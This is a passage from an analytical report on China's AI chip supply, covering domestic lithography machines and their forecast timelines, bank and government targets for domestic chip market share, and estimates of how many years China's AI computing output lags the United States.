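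TrendForce describes the Yuliangsheng machine that SMIC began testing in 2025 as a 28 nm tool that could make 7 nm chips through multipatterning, and possibly 5 nm chips at lower yields. Tom's Hardware compares the machine's design to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008.

Many of the machines' critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output in 2026 to delays at those suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the projection lenses come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses come from used ASML machines, Aishengna must find an old machine to strip for each new one it builds, and building 20 in 2027 would be very hard.

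### What the DUV machines could add at 7 nm

If imports stopped, China would keep the machines it already has. Low and colleagues say it imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, an average of 45 a year. SMIC's output wouldn't fall immediately unless a servicing ban also put machines out of action, but further growth would depend on Chinese-made machines.

Aishengna hasn't published the speed of its machine, so its effect on chip output can only be a rough illustration. The number of finished wafers that one machine can support each month is

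wafers exposed per hour × 720 hours × share of time in use ÷ exposures per wafer

The table assumes that a 7 nm wafer needs 35 immersion exposures. The 25 machines are those planned for 2026 and 2027 together.

| Performance of each machine | 5 machines | 25 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wafers an hour, in use 70% of the time | 7,200 wspm | 36,000 wspm |
| 50 wafers an hour, in use 40% of the time | 2,100 wspm | 10,300 wspm |

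Both cases are slow compared with ASML's best immersion machine, which exposes 330 wafers an hour. But Nikkei Asia's sources put China's total 7 nm- and 5 nm-class output below 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, so even the less favourable case, 10,300 wafers a month, would raise that by more than half. At the illustrative yields used earlier, 10,300 wafers a month would provide enough logic for about 2.5 million Ascend 950s a year.

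The first Chinese machines probably can't align layers well enough to print the finest parts of a 7 nm chip in volume, but SMIC could use them for coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the difficult ones. Every exposure that a Chinese machine takes over frees time on an ASML machine, so the table can still be accurate even if no Chinese machine ever prints a critical layer.

A larger obstacle is that makers of other chips would also want the machines. The first machines were to go to CXMT and Hua Hong as well as SMIC. Tom's Hardware thinks CXMT would benefit even from a less accurate machine, because lithography limits how fast it can expand its DRAM production.

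Chinese chipmakers have usually preferred ASML's machines because they give higher yields and process more wafers. Export controls limit that choice, and Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that for Chinese customers "it may be this or nothing." Huawei is also funding lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories, according to Stanciuc. Access to factories matters because toolmakers improve their machines mainly by finding out what goes wrong on a customer's production line.

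### Earlier announcements that slipped

SMEE's history is a reason to be cautious about announced dates. The government chose the company in 2002 to develop a non-immersion DUV machine. SMEE built a 90 nm prototype in 2011, but Low and colleagues describe its sales as negligible. In December 2023, an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. No factory has put that machine into production, according to Tom's Hardware.

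In September 2024, China publicised another DUV machine. Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"* described it as far inferior to ASML's machines, which could align layers to within 1.3 nm. Ahn told Jo that years after China announced a machine of this type, there were still no reports of anyone using it in mass production.

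In March 2025, TrendForce relayed reports that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. Neither appears to have happened, and Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed the plan.

The July 2026 deliveries are better evidence than any of these announcements because the machines have reportedly reached customers. The next useful evidence would be production wafers made on one of these machines, with figures for speed and yield.

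### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese companies have made much more progress with other chipmaking machines. Tom's Hardware gives their shares of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, citing China's semiconductor industry association:

| Type of machine | Chinese share |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18% |
| All chipmaking equipment | 35% |

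The overall share was about 10 percent three years earlier. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025, ahead of the American company KLA. Since the end of that year, the government has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

These shares cover all chip factories, including the many that make simple chips, so they overstate China's independence at 7 nm. The lithography figure is the most misleading because most of the machines it counts are for packaging or older chips. Inspection is a more serious weakness than its higher share suggests, because a shortage of these machines has held back SMIC's yields. China also lags in materials. Low and colleagues put Chinese suppliers' share of the photoresists used in DUV lithography below 1 percent, and say that Chinese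 work on EUV photoresist has barely begun.

### Forecasts from ASML's history

Low and colleagues made the most detailed public forecast, in June 2026. They date large-scale commercial production and ignore first light and first chips. One of their methods matches China's latest machine to an old ASML machine, then assumes that China will need as long as ASML did from there. They judge the Shenzhen prototype to be about equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV in 2020, so the forecast is

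2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037 at the earliest

2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039 at the latest

The other method uses the history of the whole industry. The first commercial EUV consortium formed in 1997, 23 years before 5 nm production. Adding 23 years to the start of China's effort gives 2038 if it began in 2015, when EUV became a national goal, or 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. For Chinese DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips at commercial scale, the same two methods give 2033 to 2036 and 2032 to 2038.

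The results depend heavily on which ASML machines the Chinese ones are matched to. ASML shipped its demonstration machines to customers, whereas the Shenzhen prototype hasn't exposed a wafer. Matching it to ASML's first prototype of 2001 instead would move the EUV forecast to 2044. But there are also good reasons to think China will be faster than ASML. It knows which approach works and can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried before tin. It has recruited ASML's engineers, can steal designs, and has a state fund with about $48 billion to invest, partly in lithography. Increasingly capable AI could also speed up simulation and experiments, a possibility that Low and colleagues call a large source of uncertainty.

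Chinese suppliers lack Zeiss's decades of experience with precision optics, and SMIC can't teach a toolmaker as much as TSMC taught ASML. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine is certainly feasible and "it's just a question of timeline".

### The dated forecasts side by side

Some experts estimate how many years China is behind, which is harder to turn into a date. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV leaves China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). He gave the same range in 2024, so by this estimate China has not narrowed the gap in two years. The head of Zeiss says China is about 15 years behind in EUV, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026). If China stays 15 years behind, it will reach ASML's 2019 position, when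 the first commercial EUV chips came out, in 2034, and will match the machines of 2026 in 2041.

The bank UBS compares China's present lithography with ASML's in about 2004, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML took about 15 more years to reach mass production with EUV. At the same pace, China would do so in about 2041. UBS itself says only that China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade.

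In the table, the forecast by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis comes from Low and colleagues' account of a March 2026 interview.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **EUV** | | |
| Government goal, in Reuters | First working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project, in Reuters | First working chips | 2030 |
| Patel, in Low and colleagues | Pre-commercial machines | By 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, in Li | Mass production of a light source only | 2029–2031 |
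| Experts, in Jo | Viable machine | After 2036 |
| UBS, in TrendForce | EUV machines | After 2036 |
| Low and colleagues | Commercial 5 nm production | 2037–2044 |
| **Immersion DUV** | | |
| UBS, in TrendForce | High-volume production of machines | 2028–2031 |
| Patel, in Low and colleagues | Fully Chinese machines | By 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Commercial 7 nm production | 2032–2038 |

Most of these dates are compatible. ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006, 13 years before its customers sold chips made with EUV, so Patel and UBS could both be right. A first Chinese EUV chip around 2030 is plausible. Volume production is more likely in the late 2030s, or perhaps a few years sooner if China's advantages over ASML at the same stage prove large. EUV is therefore unlikely to affect how many AI chips China makes before 2030. Chinese DUV machines could start to affect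 that number by then, at first by supplementing imported ones.

China would also begin EUV production with very few machines. By comparison, ASML delivered 44 EUV systems in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026, and plans for more than 80 in 2027. That would be about 190 in three years, on top of those its customers already had.

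## Bank forecasts and state targets for the domestic share of the market

Lithography experts don't expect China to make advanced chips in volume on its own EUV machines before the late 2030s, but banks expect Chinese companies to supply most of China's AI chips by 2030 or sooner. Both forecasts can be right because the banks measure self-sufficiency by Chinese companies' market share, regardless of where a chip's parts come from. Morgan Stanley, for example, expects the Chinese designer Iluvatar to gain from the shift to domestic chips and considers it an advantage that TSMC makes some of Iluvatar's chips.

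### What each forecast counts

Lin, Rasgon and Zhu (2025) made the table's first forecast for the brokerage Bernstein in *China AI*. Bernstein later raised its figures, and Aigazine reported the new ones. Morgan Stanley has given three figures for 2030. GMT8 Press reported the first, Morgan Stanley's *China AI* (2026) contains the second, and the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported the third. TrendForce's June figures come from Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, and its August figure comes from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). The Goldman Sachs forecast comes from Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026).

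| Forecaster | Date | What the share covers | Starting level | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | July 2025 | AI chips, by value | 17% in 2023 | 55% in 2027 |
| Bernstein | Later | AI chips, by value | 19% in 2023 | 93% in 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | March 2026 | AI chips, by value | 33% in 2024 | 76% in 2030 |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | AI chips, by value | 41% in 2025 | 86% in 2030 |
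| Morgan Stanley | Mid-2026 | AI chips, by value | — | About 70% in 2030 |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | AI servers | 66% in 2025 | 79% in 2026 |
| TrendForce | August 2026 | High-end AI chips | — | Nearly 90% in 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | Wafers at 7 nm and below | 8% in 2025 | 66% in 2035 |

Analysts disagree even about Chinese companies' share of the market in 2025. IDC counted 4 million AI chips sold in China that year, 41 percent of them from Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Bernstein later put the Chinese share at 58 percent, according to gotodistance, a poster in the online forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. TrendForce's figure of 66 percent includes chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves.

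TrendForce's three projections of the domestic share in 2026 cover different markets. The first, cited by CSIS, was 50 percent for AI chips, the second was 79 percent for AI servers, and the third was 90 percent for high-end chips only. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change of market.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 76 percent, summarised by Index.vn, shows its method most clearly. The bank expected Chinese cloud companies to invest $130 billion in 2030 and spend 51 percent of it on AI chips and related infrastructure, creating a market of about $67 billion. On the supply side, it expected output at 12 nm and below to grow from 8,000 wafers a month in 2023 to 50,000 in 2030, and yield to reach about 50 percent. It valued the resulting chips at $51 billion, or 76 percent of the market.

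The forecast therefore depends on the same uncertain wafer and yield figures as the models of SMIC's output. The bank once cut its revenue forecast for Chinese AI chips by half because of SMIC's poor yields, as Wccftech reported. Its three figures for 2030 also show how misleading a share can be without the size of the market:

| Date | Market in 2030 | Chinese share | Chinese sales | Foreign sales |
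|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $67 billion | 76% | $51 billion | $16 billion |
| April and May 2026 | $67 billion | 86% | $58 billion | $9 billion |
| Mid-2026 | $91 billion | About 70% | $64 billion | $27 billion |

The bank raised its forecast of Chinese chipmakers' sales by about 10 percent, but their forecast share of the market dropped from 86 to 70 percent because the bank raised its forecast of foreign chipmakers' sales much more.

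Goldman Sachs forecasts wafer supply rather than AI chip sales. It expects Chinese supply of wafers at 7 nm and below to grow by 46 percent a year until 2035, which would cut the shortfall from 92 percent of demand to 34 percent. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, describes the remaining 66 percent as advanced-node self-sufficiency. The forecast includes wafers used for phone processors, and it counts a wafer made on SMIC's N+3 process the same as a TSMC wafer with twice as many transistors.

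Growth of 46 percent a year multiplies supply by 44 in ten years. A rise in the domestic share from 8 to only 66 percent therefore implies that demand also grows about fivefold, or 18 percent a year. If demand grew by 25 percent a year instead, the same Chinese supply would cover only about 38 percent of it. The supply forecast is moderate compared with Chinese plans. Supply would grow from 20,000 wafers a month in 2025 to about 130,000 in 2030, far less than the extra 500,000 that one of Nikkei Asia's sources described.

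### How the share can reach 100 percent

Suppose a country buys 60 imported AI chips and 40 domestic ones, all at the same price, and each imported chip is four times as powerful as a domestic one. The domestic share is 40 percent, and the country gets 60 × 4 + 40 = 280 units of computing power. The next year a ban stops all imports, and domestic factories raise output to 50 chips. The domestic share rises to 100 percent, but the country gets only 50 units. A rival that buys 1,000 of the more powerful chips each year gets 4,000 units, so the country falls from 7 percent of the rival's computing power to about 1 percent.

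If a country makes 50 AI chips and imports none, its buyers might still want 100. Dividing domestic output by the number they want gives 50 percent self-sufficiency, but dividing it by the number they manage to buy gives 100 percent.

Bernstein's figures for 2025 show the same effect in a real market. Before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, Lin and colleagues expected Chinese customers to spend $39.5 billion on AI chips, 37 percent of it with Chinese suppliers. They estimated that the ban would bring those suppliers only $1.5 billion in extra sales and leave $12.6 billion of demand unmet. When Washington decided to allow the H20 again, they raised their estimate of total supply to $37 billion. These numbers imply the following shares:

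| Scenario for 2025 | AI chips sold in China | Chinese suppliers' sales | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | $39.5 billion | $14.6 billion | 37% |
| H20 banned | $26.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 60% |
| H20 sales resume | $37.0 billion | $16.1 billion | 44% |

In the scenario with the ban, the Chinese share is 23 percentage points higher, although Chinese suppliers sell only 10 percent more. Bernstein later estimated the share for the year at 58 percent, close to the share in that scenario.

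Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship over 83 percent more high-end AI chips in 2026. If all Chinese suppliers grew at that rate, their shipments would rise from 1.65 million chips to about 3 million. If those made up 90 percent of the market, as TrendForce forecasts, China would buy about 3.4 million chips in total, fewer than the 4 million it bought in 2025. The average chip would probably also be weaker.

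Bernstein's forecast that supply will exceed demand in 2028 also depends on how it counts demand. It expects Chinese companies to be able to supply $91 billion of AI chips that year and Chinese customers to want $88 billion. Dividing supply by demand gives a self-sufficiency rate of just over 100 percent. Customers would still buy some foreign chips, so Chinese companies' share of sales would be 93 percent.

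A surplus measured in dollars means only that Chinese suppliers could meet the spending expected from customers, who might get several times as much computing power for the same money if they could buy Nvidia's best chips. The surplus also requires Chinese supply to more than double in one year, from $39 billion in 2027. Bernstein has already moved its date later. In 2025, Lin and colleagues thought demand could fall short of supply by 2027. There is no sign of demand running out in 2026. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

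### Nvidia's decline in China

Nvidia says it had 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls. Bernstein estimated its share at 66 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and forecast 8 percent for 2026. KrASIA reports the 2026 figure alongside an estimate that local suppliers could meet 80 percent of Chinese demand. In May 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share was already zero.

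By IDC's count, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was well above 8 percent in the first half of 2026. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the roughly 2 million AI chips sold in China in those six months and was still the largest supplier. Even if Nvidia sold nothing more in 2026, the Chinese market would have to reach 8.5 million chips that year for Nvidia's share to be only 8 percent.

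The sources may conflict partly because they count different chips. Huang was probably talking about official sales of data-centre chips, and Tom's Hardware says Nvidia officially shipped no new ones to Chinese customers in that period, though some arrived unofficially. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC didn't say which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent, or whether they include the B200 and B300. If IDC counted smuggled chips or weaker cards, a forecast limited to legal sales of high-end chips could give Nvidia a much lower share without being wrong. But IDC's figures make it hard to believe that Chinese companies supply 90 percent of all AI chips bought in China.

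IDC's figures also contradict reports that Huawei had already passed Nvidia. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) described Huawei as overtaking Nvidia in China in June, but IDC put Huawei at 572,000 chips for the first half of the year, about 100,000 fewer than Nvidia. Huawei could easily take the lead in the second half, since its shipments are rising and Nvidia's are falling. The *Financial Times*, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, expected Huawei to have the largest share for the year.

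Much of the change in shares comes from Nvidia's lost sales. IDC says Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent, or about 530,000 chips, from the first half of 2025. Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Without Nvidia's decline, the same Huawei shipments would have been about 23 percent of the market instead of 28 percent.

Both governments contributed to that decline. The United States limited what Nvidia could sell, and by early 2026 China was also rejecting chips that Washington had approved. According to the *Financial Times*, Beijing told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad, while American rules required the licensed H200s to stay in China. Companies could not obey both rules, and the shipments stalled at customs.

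Morgan Stanley gives more weight to cost. It found that Chinese developers were willing to use domestic chips if the cost per token was competitive, and that the best Chinese chips roughly match Nvidia's older A100 and H20 on that measure. It estimates that running a data centre on Chinese chips costs 30 to 60 percent less than running one on the Nvidia chips available in China. Cost probably matters to these buyers, but the bank compares only products that China can obtain. Chinese chips are competitive partly because China cannot obtain their strongest rivals, such as Nvidia's newer GB300, which Nvidia says produces up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as the H200.

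### Where share forecasts are useful

Share forecasts are most useful for estimating revenue. An investor can multiply Morgan Stanley's forecast of the domestic share by its forecast of the market's size to estimate how much revenue Chinese chip companies will earn, or how much Nvidia could lose. The bank estimates that Chinese suppliers will sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, which would be more than half of that total.

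The forecasts also give a rough idea of China's direct dependence on imported chips. If Chinese companies supplied 86 percent of the market in 2030, a complete ban on foreign AI chips would remove 14 percent of purchases by value, compared with 59 percent in 2025. But market shares don't account for the foreign machines and parts used to make Chinese chips, including the TSMC dies and Korean memory that were probably in most of the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025.

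Market share also doesn't distinguish between chips used to train models and chips used to run them. Li (2026) makes this distinction in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips and then ran it on Huawei's 950PR. Market share doesn't measure computing power either. Bernstein's 93 percent forecast is for 2028, when Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia if it relies on Chinese HBM.

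### State targets and their record

China's government has its own targets for domestic chips and total computing power. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a national network of data centres, projected for 2028, in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese.

Chinese chipmakers would struggle to supply the network on time. If half of the money went to chips and 80 percent of those were Chinese, domestic suppliers would have to deliver about $118 billion of chips. Bernstein expects them to supply $19 billion in 2026 and $39 billion in 2027. Even if the network took every chip from those two years, about half of its Chinese chips would have to come from the surge that Bernstein forecasts for 2028.

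The goal for total computing power is modest compared with Nvidia's sales. Hart reports that the industry ministry wants China to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. Official Chinese figures usually refer to 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 1 PFLOPS (0.001 exaFLOPS), so the target is equal to about 10 million H100s. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the target is equal to about 5 million. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 23 million H100e in 2026 alone, more than twice the computing power China would have if it just met its 2030 target. Chips that China has already imported would presumably count towards the target.

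China has a poor record of meeting its earlier targets. Made in China 2025, an industrial policy launched in 2015, came with goals of 40 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made only about 16 percent of the chips the country used in 2020, by value, and that Chinese-owned companies made about 6 percent. It expected the 16 percent to rise to only about 19 percent by 2025. Ren Zhengfei's goal for 2028 is almost the same as the 70 percent goal for 2025. According to Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025), the target has widened from making chips to making the machines and materials, and full self-sufficiency is unlikely any time soon.

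The 80 percent target for the data centres is easier to meet than the Made in China 2025 targets. Those covered every kind of chip, including processors and memory that private manufacturers bought for phones and computers, many of which were for export. The government has much more control over what goes into a national network of data centres. If Chinese factories can't make enough chips, it can still reach 80 percent by building fewer data centres.

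## Converting the production gap into years behind the United States

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026. But Nvidia's output has grown so quickly that it was at Huawei's present level only about three years ago. Published estimates of how far China is behind range from a few months to 15 years, mostly because they measure different things, such as AI models, single chips or lithography.

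### The lag formula

Suppose American output is R times China's and has grown by a factor of g each year. L years ago it was smaller than today by a factor of g^L. It equalled China's present output when g^L = R, so the compute lag is

L = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With R = 26, this gives

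L = ln 26 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 3.6 years

This lag and the others derived here are arithmetic on Epoch AI's estimates, not forecasts by Epoch AI.

Because the formula uses logarithms, large errors in estimated output cause fairly small errors in the lag. Doubling R adds about nine months. The fourfold disagreement over how many Ascends Huawei made in 2025 changes the lag by about a year and a half.

The lag also depends on the growth rate, which has not been constant. Epoch AI's records show quarterly sales rising about sixfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023. Growth of 2.5 times a year from 2024 to 2026 accounts for a factor of 6.25 of the gap. That leaves a factor of about 4.2, which sixfold annual growth covers in 0.8 years, for a total lag of 2.8 years. But this calculation places the surge slightly too late, because Nvidia's total 2024 output was only three times that of 2023.

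A more reliable method is to find when Nvidia's output was at Huawei's current level. The table's 2025 figure for Nvidia is a full-year estimate based on its sales up to late October.

| Year | Nvidia (H100e) | Huawei (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.27 million | — | — |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | — | — |
| 2024 | 3.3 million | 0.18 million | 18 |
| 2025 | About 8.5 million | 0.53 million | 16 |
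| 2026 | 23 million | 0.88 million | 26 |

Nvidia sold 880,000 H100e in the twelve months to early November 2023, so Huawei's lag at the end of 2026 is about 3.1 years, up from about 2.4 years a year earlier. The lag grew during 2026 because Huawei's output rose by only two-thirds while Nvidia's rose 2.7 times.

### The lag in 2028 and 2030

For 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e if it relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. The formula gives

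ln 100 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 5.0 years

Nvidia's sales records lead to the same answer, since the company sold about 1 million H100e in the year to December 2023. The lookup method has the advantage of not requiring a forecast of Nvidia's output in 2028.

| Huawei's output | H100e | When Nvidia's yearly output was that high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all chips | 880,000 | Late 2023 | 3.1 years |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 121,000 | About the end of 2021 | About 5 years |
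| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | Late 2023 | 5 years |
| 2028, with 2 million chips like the 950PR added | About 2 million | Mid-2024 | 4.5 years |
| 2030, optimistic memory scenario | 12–18 million | During 2026 | About 4.5 years |

The table's second row goes back further than the sales records, so it is based on the assumption that Nvidia's sales before 2022 grew by a factor of 2.3 each year, the rate Epoch AI found for Nvidia's total installed computing power since 2019.

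The lag estimates of about three years for 2026 and five for 2028 are not directly comparable, because only the 2026 figure includes the 950PR and chips with foreign memory. For chips with Chinese HBM alone, the lag is about five years at both dates, so Chinese memory makers would only be matching Nvidia's past growth.

Even in the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would be further behind Nvidia than it is now. Its output would reach a level that Nvidia passed between about May and October 2026.

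### How fast China would have to grow to catch up

If Chinese output grows by a factor of c each year, the ratio R shrinks by a factor of c ÷ g each year. The time until parity is therefore

T = ln R ÷ (ln c − ln g)

China never catches up if c is equal to g or smaller. The table starts from the 2026 ratio of 26.

| China's yearly growth factor | US grows 1.5× a year | US grows 2× a year | US grows 2.5× a year |
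|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 years | Never | Never |
| 2.5 | 6 years | 15 years | Never |
| 3 | 5 years | 8 years | 18 years |
| 4 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |

At the current American growth rate, China would reach parity in about 2033 if its output quadrupled every year and in about 2044 if it tripled every year.

Huawei has not been growing that fast. Its computing power grew by a factor of 2.9 in 2025, with the help of its foreign stockpiles, but only 1.7 in 2026. Its growth over the two years averaged a factor of 2.2 a year, compared with 2.6 for Nvidia.

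Growth could speed up as Chinese memory factories expand. In Epoch AI's model, output of AI chips that use Chinese HBM would grow 2.9-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, and 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2030 in the optimistic scenario. These rates are high because they start from very little output. Measured from Huawei's total output in 2026, the optimistic scenario for 2030 implies growth of only 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year.

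The longer results are unrealistic as forecasts. If China's output quadrupled every year until 2033, it would reach 14 billion H100e a year, more than 600 times what Nvidia will make in 2026, and American output would have grown to the same level. Shortages of money, factories or electricity would probably slow both countries long before then, and the date of parity would depend heavily on which slowed first.

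### Electricity and American growth

Electricity is the shortage most likely to slow the United States first. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030. The contributor argues that China might have EUV lithography by then, while the United States runs into power shortages that China won't face.

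For China to match American AI chip output in 2032, its annual growth factor would have to be 1.7 times America's. If American output doubled each year, Chinese output would have to grow 3.4-fold each year. Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to help by then, since volume chip production with them is more likely in the late 2030s.

At the power rating of Nvidia's B300, chips totalling 23 million H100e would draw about 13 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 25 gigawatts. The true figure will be lower because Nvidia's new Rubin chips are more efficient, and some chips will go to other countries. American companies still need a great deal of new power every year to run the chips they buy.

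Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile for this reason, citing limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. It also finds that data centre projects move faster in the United States than in most other countries. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's rapid construction of power plants could help narrow the gap. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, makes a similar argument in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and treats electricity as America's weakest point.

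China needs some of that advantage to make up for less efficient chips. An Ascend 910C uses about 910 watts per H100e and Nvidia's B200 about 475, based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's records. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At Horinger's power use per H100e, all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts.

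China could supply that much power many times over, so more electricity wouldn't let it install more AI chips unless it could also make or import them. Power could shorten the lag mainly if a shortage in the United States slowed American growth. Such a shortage might not appear in chip sales figures at first, because companies could keep buying chips that they have to leave idle.

### Counting companies besides Huawei and Nvidia

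Other American designers add a great deal to Nvidia's total. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

Counting every company on both sides, instead of only Nvidia and Huawei, barely changes the estimated lag. Nvidia accounts for just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. If it also accounted for 60 percent of new production, the worldwide total for 2026 would be about 38 million H100e, nearly all of it from American designers. Adding Cambricon and other Chinese companies to Huawei gives China roughly 1.25 million. The ratio is then about 30, and the formula gives a lag of 3.7 years instead of 3.6.

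The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, offers a more pessimistic comparison for China. It cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Those figures imply that the United States will produce 43 to 111 times as many as Huawei, a lag of 4.1 to 5.1 years.

The longer lag comes from a lower estimate of Huawei's output, not from counting more American companies. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so the American total is about 17 million H100e, which is less than Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone. The Huawei estimate converts to between 160,000 and 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's 880,000. Even the upper figure is below the roughly 500,000 that Epoch AI's estimate would give without the 950PR, so that chip doesn't explain the whole difference.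 The lower Huawei estimate adds between six months and a year and a half to the lag.

### Installed computing power

AI companies use chips for several years, so what they can do depends on the chips they already have as well as the latest year's production. China is closer to the United States in installed computing power than in chip production because it has bought many Nvidia chips, both legally and through smugglers.

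The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to work out where chips went. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures shares by electrical power, using Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips.

| Source | Date | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
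| Epoch AI | May 2025 | Performance of known AI clusters | About 75% | 15% |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Electrical power of AI chips, by owner | — | About 11% |

At growth of 2.5 times a year, the first row's ratio of 7.2 converts to a lag of 2.2 years, and the second row's ratio of 5 converts to 1.8 years. The cluster data are older and less complete, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that the Chinese figures in them are lower bounds because China discloses so little. Measuring by electrical power probably overstates China's share, since its chips use more power for the same arithmetic.

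Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts worldwide capacity at 17.1 million H100e, a figure that fits the end of 2025. If the shares were the same then, the United States had about 12.3 million H100e and China 1.7 million. Based on Epoch AI's sales records, and again assuming a constant 72 percent share, the United States had 1.7 million in about March 2024. On these assumptions, China was a little under two years behind.

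Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in China's total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. If all of that uncertainty carried through to the total, the lag could differ by about eight months between the low and high ends of the range.

China's share of the stock will probably fall unless it imports many more chips. If the world makes about 40 million H100e in 2026, China would need to obtain about 4 million to keep a 10 percent share, but its own companies will make only about 1.25 million. McGuire found in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that this would rise to nine times by 2027.

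Europe 2031 instead assumes that China's share will rise to about 15 percent by 2031. The stock is growing so quickly that most of what exists in 2031 will have been made in the previous two or three years. China would therefore have to obtain around 15 percent of new computing power in those years, but even in the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output would be only 3 to 4.5 percent of Nvidia's. That rise looks unlikely without large imports, though it would be easier if the share is measured in gigawatts and Chinese chips stay inefficient.

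### Location, ownership and use

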